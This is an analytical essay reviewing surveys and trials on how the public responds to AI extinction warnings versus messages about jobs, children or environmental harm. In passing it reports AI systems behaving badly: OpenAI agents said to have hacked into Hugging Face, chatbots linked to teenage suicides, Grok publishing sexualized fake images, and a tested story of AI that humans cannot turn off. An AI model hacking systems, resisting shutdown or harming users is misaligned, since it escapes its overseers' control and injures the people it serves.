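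Graham and Coppock recommend asking people what they would have thought if they hadn't known the information. According to the paper's *Errata*, asking directly about change gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often than this alternative does. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* compared the two approaches in questions about a new Covid variant. When asked directly, 39% of people said the variant had made them more concerned, compared with 17% under the alternative wording. Wilson's 79% could be inflated in the same way, though the Covid result can't show by how much.

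The gradual story looks like the best text, but the differences between the four could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). Wilson acknowledges this. He then misreads a related statistic, Cohen's *f*, as showing that the texts had a "moderate impact" on concern. In this analysis, *f* measures how much the four texts differ from each other. It comes from *F*, which compares the variation between the four averages with the variation among readers of the same text:

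$$f = \sqrt{\frac{3F}{96}}$$

for four groups and 100 people. If all four texts had made everyone much more concerned, *f* would have been close to zero. For regulation, *F* was 0.99, and a value of about 1 is what a researcher should expect if the four texts work equally well.

If a larger study confirmed the result for the gradual story, it would matter for the choice between framings, because the story ends with AI systems in control and humans unable to turn them off but never mentions extinction. Only the text on experts' warnings mentions it. The larger study would need to use texts of equal length, since readers of the story spent more than twice as long on the survey as readers of the experts' warnings.

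The text on experts' warnings also told readers that most AI researchers in a survey had estimated at least a 5% chance of extinction or another catastrophe. None of its 25 readers said they had become less concerned. Wilson asked readers about their concern, not for an estimate that they could move toward 5%, so this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result.

### An evening at Harvard, 2026

The Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 lasted about an hour, so its audience heard much more than a few paragraphs of argument. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. He then talked with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and audience questions took another 13. Kestin raised objections, including that systems trained on human writing might understand human values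 better than earlier kinds of AI would.

Kestin and Soares compared the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

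Agreement with the Center for AI Safety statement started at 93%, which left little room for change, and rose to 96%. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. People's confidence in their estimates also rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

The less people said they had known about the subject, the more their estimates rose. (The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.)

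| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The simplest explanation is that newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, while the others had already taken them into account. The four groups started with similar estimates, so the more familiar people didn't have less room to raise theirs. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just changed their mind may have decided that they hadn't known much before, which could produce part of the pattern.

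Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the objections. But only two experts changed their answers, and the researchers themselves call the evidence weak.

The audience had chosen to attend, and even before Soares spoke, 57% put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 40% or higher. Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed from 29 May to 3 June 2026 thought extinction from AI was likely. The questions differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the audience was clearly unusual. The newcomers were unusual too, since most people who know little about AI risk don't go to an evening event about it.

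Another 40 people answered the survey before the event but not after it. Some of them may have left because they were unconvinced or bored. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered beforehand would be about 4.4 points.

Kestin and Soares report that their data are 3,734 times more likely under the best-fitting hypothesis than if people had been equally likely to move up or down. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the ratio can't distinguish the effect of good arguments from that of social pressure. The reassuring studies of demand characteristics don't rule out social pressure here, because they tested people answering online, while the Harvard audience answered in a room with the speaker. Anonymous polling should have reduced the pressure, though.

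A lottery for seats at an oversubscribed talk would provide a real control group. The organizers could send the same survey to attendees and to people who lost the lottery, and ask both groups to answer at home a few days later.

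## The Seismic Foundation's ranking of eighteen messages

The Seismic Foundation, which researches how to talk to the public about AI, tested 18 short messages to help campaigns choose which danger to mention. On 20 and 21 October 2025, it showed 1,063 Americans different combinations of the messages to find out which would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact their local representative. Trippenbach and colleagues published the results the following month. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

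### Six themes with three messages each

The six themes were jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The weapons theme is about catastrophe. No theme was devoted to the loss of humanity's future.

The messages also used different tactics. Some described a risk directly, some appealed to consensus or to what other people think, and some told a story. One of the mental health stories read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

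The respondents came from five online panels with demographic quotas. Trippenbach and colleagues weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote, so the sample probably resembles the American public more closely than most of the Prolific samples in earlier tests.

### How MaxDiff scores work

With 15 questions of four messages, and all 18 messages appearing equally often, each person saw each message about

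$$\frac{15 \times 4}{18} \approx 3.3$$

times, which makes about 3,540 showings per message across the sample. The simplest MaxDiff score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked best} - \text{times picked worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

A message's score runs from −1, if everyone picks it as worst whenever they see it, to +1, if everyone picks it as best. For example, a message shown 3,540 times, and picked as best 1,100 times and as worst 750 times, would score 350 divided by 3,540, or about 0.10.

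Trippenbach and colleagues don't state their formula, but they take an average of zero to mean that people picked the messages as best and worst almost equally often, which fits this formula.

Each question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the 18 scores must average zero if all the messages appear equally often. Some messages will almost certainly have negative scores, even if every message would persuade people to act.

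Random error in the scores is small. If people chose at random, each showing would add +1 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of one half. The standard error of a message's score would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{3{,}540}} \approx 0.012$$

The real figure is larger, perhaps 0.02, because the same person tends to judge a message the same way each time. That is still precise enough to tell apart messages whose scores differ by 0.1 points.

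An average score can also hide disagreement. A message that 40% of people pick as best and 40% as worst scores zero, and so does one that hardly anyone picks as either. The difference matters for a petition, which needs signatures from a committed minority and loses little if everyone else finds the message unconvincing. An extinction warning could have a poor average score and still be the best way to recruit the few people who would act on it.

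### Results by theme and audience

| Theme | Result overall | Groups in which it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over, especially those with adult children |
| Children | High, with the least variation in scores | The same older group, women, people without children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often picked as worst | People aged 25 to 34 |
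| Mental health | More often picked as worst | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24 (fourth of six) |

Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk in their abstract as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but their results contradict this. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but 18- to 24-year-olds placed it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues repeat the claim in an online summary, which omits the youngest group's ranking.

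The exception for young adults may not mean much either. About 12% of American adults are aged 18 to 24, so the group probably had around 125 people. A small change in their scores could have moved a theme up or down a place. Anyone planning a campaign about extinction for students would need to repeat the test with many more of them.

The weapons theme's result gives some support to warning about catastrophe rather than extinction. The theme beat existential risk overall, and it appealed most to Trump voters, whom AI safety campaigns might otherwise struggle to reach. The result for the "catastrophic tools" argument in AI Impacts' small poll weakly supports the same approach.

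But the two themes differ in more than the number of deaths. An attack with AI-designed weapons has a human culprit and resembles dangers people know from the news. Extinction may involve an AI system acting on its own, which many people find harder to believe. Trippenbach and colleagues also suspect that worries about global security raised the weapons scores that October. To find out whether people respond better when some of humanity survives, researchers would need to test two descriptions of the same attack, one with survivors and one without.

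According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), Seismic found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among concerns about AI, after job losses and the effect on human relationships. The reporter doesn't name the study, but it may be an earlier Seismic poll in five countries, since relationships weren't one of the six themes. This ranking of people's worries differs from the message ranking, which was based on what people thought would make them act.

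Jobs illustrate that difference. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to them with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. If that is typical, the message that people find most compelling could lead them to retrain instead of writing to a representative.

The respondents were also only predicting which messages would move them. Battiston and colleagues' petition showed that far more people promise to act than do. The order of the messages could still be right, and a British trial that measured willingness to act produced a similar order.

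### How much three messages can tell us about a theme

The therapist message did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. The theme's other two messages average zero, so if the therapist message scored −0.30, the theme scored −0.10.

If Seismic had written a better third message about mental health, that theme would have looked average instead of weak. Seismic also tested the existential-risk theme with three messages, which could be unusually poor or unusually good examples of an extinction warning. If they are unusually good, the theme is even weaker than it looks.

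More respondents wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose that messages on the same theme typically vary with a standard deviation of 0.15. The difference between the averages of two themes, with three messages each, then has a standard error of

$$0.15 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}} \approx 0.12$$

even with a million respondents. Two themes would have to differ by about 0.24 before a researcher could be confident that the gap came from the subject and not from the particular sentences. The figure of 0.15 is invented, but the error from having so few messages is probably several times larger than the error from having 1,063 people. With 20 messages per theme, the standard error would fall to about 0.05.

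Women, older people and Trump voters all place existential risk near the bottom, but they all read the same three messages. Their agreement therefore doesn't rule out clumsy wording as a reason for the low ranking.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that theme matters more than tactic, because messages about jobs and children did well whichever tactic they used. They also conclude that describing a risk works better than telling a story or appealing to consensus. The first claim has some support, since the three messages about children had similar scores. The second is weaker because comparing tactics within a theme mostly means comparing one sentence with another, and the therapist story might have failed because it was confusing. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few of the many possible messages.

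### "Not an effective theme"

From the ranking, Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". MaxDiff can't establish this, and the reason is visible in the model that researchers commonly use for such choices. Let $u_i$ stand for how compelling a person finds message *i*. The probability that the person picks it as best from a set *S* is

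$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{u_j}}$$

If every message became more compelling by the same amount *c*, the top and bottom of the fraction would both be multiplied by $e^c$, which cancels out, so the probability would stay the same. A set of messages that would all move people to protest can therefore produce the same scores as a set that would all bore them.

If the jobs messages persuaded 12 in 100 people to write to their representative and the existential-risk messages persuaded 8, existential risk would rank last but still be an effective theme. If the figures were 4 and 0, the ranking could be the same, but the conclusion that existential risk is ineffective would be correct.

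Market researchers can address this with anchored MaxDiff, which adds one question after each set, asking whether all, some or none of the four messages would make the respondent act. Seismic could have added that question to its survey. A control group would be better still, because it doesn't depend on people's predictions about themselves.

The Zurich experiments did have a control group. Their headlines about existential risk changed what people believed about AI, though the change in belief may not lead to action.

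Extinction messages may also be more persuasive with a longer explanation than in a single sentence. In Wilson's pilot study, 52% of the people who read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, but that 52% was only about 13 people, and the question was flawed. Seismic kept its messages similar in length, which is fair in one way but favors familiar subjects, such as job loss, that need no explanation. Most people need a few steps of argument to see how software could end humanity.

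A campaign with money for only one advertisement could still reasonably use the relative ranking to choose it, provided that people's choices predict what they will do and that both advertisements serve the same goal. It should then run the jobs message whether the extinction message would have persuaded 8 people in 100 or none. But this argument supports only the claim that the extinction message is less effective in a single sentence, and a campaign that can make videos, hold meetings or speak to several audiences has more options.

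### Three explanations for extinction's low rank

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail: people avoid thinking about death, they misjudge exponential growth, and the warnings don't refer to their own lives. In the abstract, they write that message testing validates their findings. But the survey tested none of the three explanations, and they acknowledge in the limitations section that they lack direct experimental evidence that the research on death and personal reference applies to AI.

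#### Avoiding thoughts of death

The explanation about death draws on terror management theory, according to which people protect themselves from the fear of death by holding more tightly to their culture's values and their self-worth. In a 1989 experiment, Rosenblatt and colleagues asked some American judges to write about their own death before setting bail in a made-up prostitution case. Those judges set bail at an average of $455, compared with $50 for the others.

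A 2010 review by Burke and colleagues combined 277 such experiments and found a fairly large average effect (a correlation of 0.35). The true average may be much smaller, because journals tend to publish positive results.

The largest replication, the Many Labs 4 project, repeated a 1994 experiment in which Americans who had written about their own death became more favorable to someone who praised the United States than to someone who criticized it. Klein and colleagues reported in 2022 that they couldn't reproduce the effect in 17 labs with 1,550 participants, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure.

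Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who defend the theory, had already objected that an earlier version of the analysis included labs with fewer participants than the preregistered plan required. When they left those labs out, they found the effect in the versions that followed the original researchers' advice. Haaf and colleagues then reanalyzed the data under many rules about which labs and participants to include. Most of their analyses gave evidence against the effect, with estimates between 0.03 and 0.18 standard deviations. The complaint about procedure was fair, but an effect that depends this much on which labs are counted is a weak basis for campaign advice.

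Even if the effect is reliable, it wouldn't explain the ranking by itself. In the classic experiments, people became harsher toward those who violated their values. The experiments didn't show people ignoring warnings, so a frightened reader might just as well turn against AI companies as ignore the message.

Other themes also brought death to mind. The weapons messages, which were about AI and mass killing, ranked above existential risk. The children theme ranked near the top, even though focus group participants discussing children repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the news had linked to chatbots.

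One anecdote points the other way. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley about a video that flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. It then reached 10 million views. One video proves little, and the title was about killing a single person, but the mention of death evidently didn't keep viewers away.

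#### Misjudging exponential growth

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people underestimate exponential growth. If something doubles every year, it will be 1,024 times its original size after ten years. Someone who expects it to grow every year by the same amount as in the first year will predict 11 times its original size.

Underestimating the speed of AI progress could explain why people think dangerous AI is far away. But it should also lead them to underestimate the threat to their jobs, which was the strongest theme. It can explain extinction's weaker result only if it affects people's views on extinction more than their views on jobs. That is possible, since job losses need less advanced AI than extinction does. A reader could also accept that AI will improve very quickly and still doubt that it would kill anyone.

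A researcher could test this explanation by giving half the participants a short lesson on exponential growth before they see the messages. If the explanation is right, the lesson should help the extinction message more than the jobs message.

#### Lack of personal reference

The third explanation relies on the *self-reference effect*, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. In the original 1977 experiment, people remembered an adjective better if they had been asked whether it described them. The effect concerns memory, but Seismic's respondents had all four messages in front of them when they chose, so they didn't need to remember any.

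The results by audience don't fit a narrow version of the explanation either. Respondents aged 65 and over were among the most drawn to messages about jobs, although most Americans of that age have retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. Many of them were presumably thinking of relatives or of children in general, so the results still fit a looser version, in which people respond to dangers they can picture happening to someone they know.

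An extinction warning is also personal in one sense, since the reader would die too. Seismic could compare "AI could end the human species" with "AI could kill you and your family" to test whether pointing this out helps.

A simpler explanation for the low rank is that many people don't believe the warning. Participants in the Zurich experiments thought existential harm from AI was less likely than immediate harm, and people may reasonably prefer to act on the problem they consider more likely. The three psychological explanations could partly explain why they consider existential harm less likely. But someone who had considered the argument and rejected it would make the same choice, and would need better evidence rather than more relatable wording to be persuaded.

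### Using jobs and children to reduce extinction risk

Trippenbach and colleagues still want campaigners to keep extinction in mind, but they propose starting with harms that people already care about and using the resulting pressure to get laws that also protect against catastrophe. In their example, the outcry over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which governments could later apply to more dangerous systems.

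They compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single movement for "the environment", but they call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction. They also warn that the campaign could stall at age limits for chatbots, or that AI companies could dismiss it as a moral panic.

The plan seems more promising for children than for jobs. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself has failed in a way that testing might catch. AI usually takes someone's job because it works well, and a safety audit wouldn't stop that. People angry about losing work may ask for retraining, unemployment pay or a tax on automation, none of which makes a powerful AI system safer. For an organization whose real concern is extinction, jobs, the top theme in the ranking, may therefore be a worse choice than children, the runner-up. MacAskill's worry about people who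 switch from beef to chicken for their health applies here too.

Trippenbach and colleagues use Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 as evidence that extinction warnings haven't mobilized people. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked around the Center for AI Safety statement and stayed low afterward, while searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after news of each death. They accept that searches are a limited guide to mobilization. Someone worried about extinction also has little reason to search for the exact phrase "AI extinction."

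They recommend two audiences in particular, which they identified from the answers to fifteen questions in Seismic's five-country survey. They condensed the answers into a few underlying dimensions and used a clustering model to sort respondents into twenty groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and worry about their own jobs. "World Guardians" are somewhat older and more affluent and worry about society in general. Both groups are more likely than average to vote and take part in civic action.

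Seismic identified these groups in its survey, not in its test of the 18 messages, so the claim that they are especially receptive to messages about jobs and children is still a prediction. World Guardians are almost twice as likely as other respondents to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations, so they would be a natural audience for a message about humanity's lost future, a theme Seismic didn't include.

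## Social Change Lab's trial of willingness to act

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, had people read about harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Seismic had instead asked Americans to predict which messages would make them act. Social Change Lab's randomized, preregistered trial covered 3,467 British adults. Environmental harms scored highest on the lab's mobilization index, with 100 points, and human extinction scored lowest, with 14.

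The trial became public in March 2026, but part of the fieldwork probably took place in the winter of 2025–26. The researchers noticed that anger about child safety surged in the written answers in the peak week of a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had published sexualized fake images, including some of children. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) covers the outcry in its issue for December 2025 to February 2026.

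### The plan for the trial

Social Change Lab already had a view about why AI had not produced a mass movement. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it argued that protests against AI had stayed local and separate, whereas the climate movement had turned scattered concerns into a global call for action. One of its examples was Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom the police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The article credits the outrage with forcing cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. (San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before the arrest, so this can't be right.)

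The lab then sought money on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, to study what it called the "mobilization gap" between people's concern about AI and their participation in campaigns. It proposed to compare harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk, and to measure both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a group. It planned for about 1,600 participants and eight conditions, or versions of what people would see, but didn't specify whether one would be a control group.

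The British trial had more than twice as many participants as planned. If it kept the eight conditions, about 433 people read each version. The larger sample matters because groups of 200 could only have detected a difference between the effects of messages about different harms if it was at least about 0.2 standard deviations, which is large for a comparison of two messages.

The lab also named a risk in its proposal, that messages which work in a controlled setting may not mobilize anyone outside it.

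### What a score of 14 means

Four of the index scores have come up repeatedly in the argument over the trial:

| Harm | Mobilization index |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Environmental harm scored exactly 100, almost certainly because it came first, since survey participants are never all as willing to act as the scale allows. The 100 therefore marks the best message in this trial, and a better one could have lowered all the other scores. Extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act against it, or that it is a seventh as mobilizing as environmental harm.

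It is harder to tell what a score of 0 means. On the simplest kind of relative index, the worst message scores 0 and the best scores 100. Extinction came last with 14, so the lab must have calculated its index differently. Zero might represent the willingness of people who read no message, or the lowest point on the answer scale. The index might also average several measures, each running from 0 for the worst message to 100 for the best. With three measures, extinction could come last on two, score 42 on the third and average 14.

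Whatever the zero point is, an index of this kind hides the size of the differences. Let *m* be the average willingness to act among people who read about a harm, $m_0$ the zero point and $m_{top}$ the average for the best harm. Then

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{m - m_0}{m_{top} - m_0}$$

People who cite the trial usually quote the scores or the ranking of the harms without the averages behind them. The next table shows two invented sets of averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, that would each produce the four scores.

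| Harm | Index | Averages if the harms barely differ | Averages if they differ a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Job loss | 58 | 2.62 | 3.08 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 | 2.58 | 2.88 |
| Human extinction | 14 | 2.53 | 2.64 |
| Zero point | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

In the first set, a gap of 0.17 points on the answer scale becomes 86 index points. With 433 people per group and a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 0.13 points. Only one of the six pairs, environmental harms and extinction, differs by more than that. The difference between job loss and extinction, 44 index points, would be within the margin of error. In the second set, all six pairs are clearly different. The index alone doesn't show which of these situations a campaign is in, so the campaign should find out before dropping its main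 message.

Real intentions to protest or donate rarely change by a full point after a few minutes of reading, so the true effects are probably closer to the first set of figures than the second. That is a guess based on other persuasion research, though, and the top and bottom of the ranking could still be right.

The ranking of harms also depends on the question asked. According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network, AI-enabled warfare, meaning weapons such as drones that operate without meaningful human oversight, caused the most concern in the trial. The network infers that warfare is the harm most likely to start a protest movement. But environmental harms ranked first on the index meant to measure willingness to mobilize.

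Extinction also ranked low in the American survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, which used different texts and a different method, so the wording of a single sentence is a less likely explanation. The two studies agree less about what to say instead. Jobs ranked first in the American survey, which had no environmental theme, but reached only 58 in Britain, where environmental harms were on the list. Children did well in America, but Social Change Lab didn't test the effects of AI companions on children.

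### Signatures

By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Only 3% signed in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, where participants had to follow a link to Change.org. Signing may have taken less effort in the British trial, or the petition may have been more appealing.

The total can't show whether any of the messages worked, or whether the extinction message produced fewer signatures than the one about environmental harm. With 433 people per group and about 26% signing, the shares in two groups would have to differ by roughly 6 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The extinction message could easily lower the share who sign by 3 or 4 points, a serious loss in a national appeal, without the trial detecting it.

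A message's effect on stated willingness to act may also differ from its effect on petition signing. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers had AI systems try to persuade people to sign petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Depending on the strategy the AI used, signing rose by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points. Support for the petition's aims rose by between 0.02 and 0.25 standardized units, so some strategies raised signing substantially while barely changing opinions. The researchers found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behavior were correlated.

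This doesn't fit well with the comparison of 317 studies described at the start, in which messages ranked much the same on attitudes, intentions and behavior. One possible reason is that the AI's strategies produced such similar numbers of signatures that there was hardly any ranking to predict. People may also sign because someone keeps asking them to, whatever the argument. If the same thing happened in Britain, the readers who scored 100 and those who scored 14 could have signed at similar rates.

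Stated preferences have been a worse guide for climate campaigners. Ganga Shreedhar, a researcher quoted by the London School of Economics, said people had told her team that gentle and polite messages would motivate them. But when the team ran Facebook advertisements to 350,000 people, urgent messages with instructions worked best. Social Change Lab's participants answered after reading and weren't choosing a favorite style, so their answers should be a better guide, but they were still predicting their own behavior.

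### Anger, timing and concern for others

Social Change Lab gives three reasons for the ranking. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on present harms than on later ones, and more willing to act on harms to others, especially people they felt responsible for.

A new data center fits this account well. It is going up near people's homes, a named company is responsible, and residents can ask a council to refuse permission. An extinction warning describes a future harm, and it is less obvious whom to be angry with or where to complain.

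The evidence that anger makes people more willing to act is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers randomly assigned what people read, not how they felt. People who already distrust technology companies may be both angrier about any AI harm and more willing to sign petitions, in which case making other people angry would achieve little. Emotions also tend to rise together, so if participants felt angry, afraid and sad, a statistical model might attribute most of the effect to anger even though fear had contributed.

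A proper test of anger would compare two versions of one warning. For example, both could explain that AI might cause human extinction, and one could add that several companies are racing to build the systems while their own executives acknowledge the danger. If the second version made people angrier and more willing to act, adding blame would be an easy way to improve extinction messages. The present ranking doesn't rule this out, so it would be premature to give up on an extinction message for failing to make people angry before testing a version designed to do so.

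Timing also needs to be tested, since some researchers think extinction could happen within a few years. An experiment could compare a warning that gives a date with the same warning without one. The third part, concern for others, is the most puzzling, since extinction would kill everyone a person feels responsible for. Disbelief is the simplest explanation for the American ranking and may be the reason here too.

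### Whether to open with extinction

Some campaigners have firmly concluded from the trial that public appeals should not open with extinction. They don't deny the risk, but they argue that AI companies have money and lobbyists, that only an organized public can outweigh them, and that people organize around power bills, children and livelihoods. They think warnings about extinction can wait until people are involved, or be kept for meetings with politicians.

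The trial supports them for a short message to the general public, though less strongly than a score of 14 suggests. The conclusion also depends on two assumptions. One is that people recruited this way will share the campaign's goals. MacAskill's worry about recruits with other motives applies here, because a resident who is angry about a data center may be content if the company builds it in the next county.

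The other assumption is that a campaign needs the average person's support. Averages can hide a committed minority, as they can in Seismic's ranking. If an extinction warning turned one adult in 10,000 into a volunteer, Britain would gain more than 5,000 volunteers, but a group of 433 readers would most likely include none.

Recent volunteer sign-ups to the campaign group PauseAI are an example of what the trial would miss. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, they doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked into the website Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and sign-ups reached 681 that week.

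That suggests extinction warnings can mobilize at least some people. But it is a poor test of the wording, because Coxon was an insider giving up his job, his warning followed months of alarming news, and PauseAI was organizing protests in three cities that same week. The same sentence from an unknown charity a year earlier might not have recruited anyone.

Several campaigns warn about both present harms and future dangers. PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, marched together in London in February 2026. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports about 300 people at the peak, against a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Pull the Plug, told the reporter that present harms and future dangers "don't have to be played out against each other". The Zurich experiments give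 her some support, because they found no consistent drop in concern about present harms after extinction headlines. The larger turnout doesn't show that mixing the messages works, because two groups can bring more people than one regardless of their message.

Creators have mixed them too. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a campaign to convince mass audiences that superintelligent AI could end civilization, using sponsored posts and a partnership with the YouTuber Hank Green. It also reports on an eight-week fellowship that required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, and allowed them to cover workplace automation.

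### ControlAI's meetings with parliamentarians

Defenders of extinction warnings often cite ControlAI, a campaign group that talks openly about extinction when it meets politicians. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports the group's claim that more than 100 British parliamentarians from different parties support its call for stronger safeguards on advanced AI. If they all sit at Westminster, they make up roughly 7% of the members of its two houses.

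This is good evidence that a politician can hear about extinction and still publicly support the cause, which some campaigners had doubted. It doesn't show that the extinction message persuaded them. ControlAI chose which politicians to approach, and those who accepted were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Some may have signed because safeguards sounded sensible, or because a colleague had signed. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have signed after a meeting about cyberattacks or fraud.

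Politicians in the meetings can also ask how software could kill anyone and get an answer, whereas survey participants have only the text. Publicly stating support is also much less risky for a politician than voting against their party. So a message can do badly in the trial and well in Parliament without either result being wrong.

ControlAI could fairly easily turn its outreach into an experiment by taking a list of politicians it hasn't yet met and randomly assigning each meeting to open with either extinction or a smaller disaster. Every meeting would end with the same request. With 100 politicians in each group, ControlAI could detect only a large difference, such as 50% agreeing after one opening and 30% after the other. That would still be more informative than the present total, which can't show whether mentioning extinction helped, hurt or made no difference.

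The trial is no better than Seismic's survey at identifying special audiences among the public. Because participants were split into eight groups, only around 43 people aged 18 to 24 would have read about extinction, fewer than in the survey.

### Andrew Ng's objection

The computer scientist Andrew Ng objects to this kind of message testing. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026), he describes a large British study in which extinction messages failed, while warfare and environmental concerns did better. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but deeply disagrees with them. He worries about organizations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI".

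Ng thinks the public already has a far worse view of data centers' environmental impact than the facts justify, and that companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He argues that campaigns that repeat whichever messages work will make such errors worse and lead to bad laws. He cites nuclear power as a precedent, saying that oil companies spent years creating fear of it and that the resulting reliance on dirtier energy caused millions of early deaths.

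Before the trial, the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt had already accused AI safety groups of testing messages to spread fear, according to the technology newsletter Ben's Bites, which summarized her article. Her examples included a finding that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

Social Change Lab told potential donors that it wanted to produce evidence AI safety campaigners could "use immediately", so it can't defend its research as purely academic. A better defence is that everyone who speaks briefly has to leave things out, and testing is a reasonable way to choose among true statements. A doctor who wants patients to stop smoking may talk to one about heart disease and to another about a new baby. Few people would call this propaganda, because the doctor believes both reasons and is open about the goal.

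That comparison also shows when Ng is right. He says he judges campaigners partly by whether they hold a consistent position or promote whatever concern will sway people at the moment. An organization fails that test if it privately considers data centers' water use trivial but campaigns on it because the issue scored 100, or if it asks parents to support chatbot rules without mentioning that its real aim is to halt the development of superintelligence. An organization that worries about both jobs and extinction, and says so to anyone who asks, does nothing wrong by mentioning jobs first.

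Even if every campaign is honest, people could end up with a badly distorted idea of which dangers are most serious. Suppose there are ten real harms, and twenty groups each test all ten and pick the most alarming. The public will hear repeatedly about one or two harms and hardly at all about the rest. Those who think extinction is the greatest danger should be as troubled by this as Ng is, because extinction would be among the first harms to drop out of the campaigns.

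The index measures how participants reacted to a text, so neither side can use it to settle what is true. Extinction would have scored 14 whether its real probability was one in a million or one in two, and the 100 for environmental harms doesn't show whether Ng is right about data centers. Effectiveness, truth and importance have to be established separately. A campaign could sensibly spend money on a less effective message because the danger it describes is much worse. If extinction messages recruited half as many people per pound, but those people worked on a problem ten times as important, the messages would still be a better use of the money.

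Candor may also have a benefit that trials of single messages cannot test. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't treat it as a priority. It advises worried people to tell friends and colleagues frankly about their concerns, since people judge which views are reasonable partly by listening to those they trust. If that is right, an extinction warning that moves nobody today may still make the next one sound less strange. A campaign that avoided the subject until it tested well would not have that effect. But repetition could also make people tired of the warning, and it would take months to test which happens.

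The Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement made extinction central to the debate, now backs an appeal that doesn't mention extinction. On 3 October 2026, the Team Human campaign began asking followers of popular online creators to sign a two-sentence statement. It opens with "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it" and calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The center doesn't explain the wording in its press release. Signers know what they are asking for, unlike in some campaigns that start with a more popular harm.

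## Voter focus groups before and after a real AI incident

Many people who respond weakly to extinction warnings may not believe them. Engagious looked for a way to make warnings of catastrophe believable to Americans on both the left and the right. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Each round included conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

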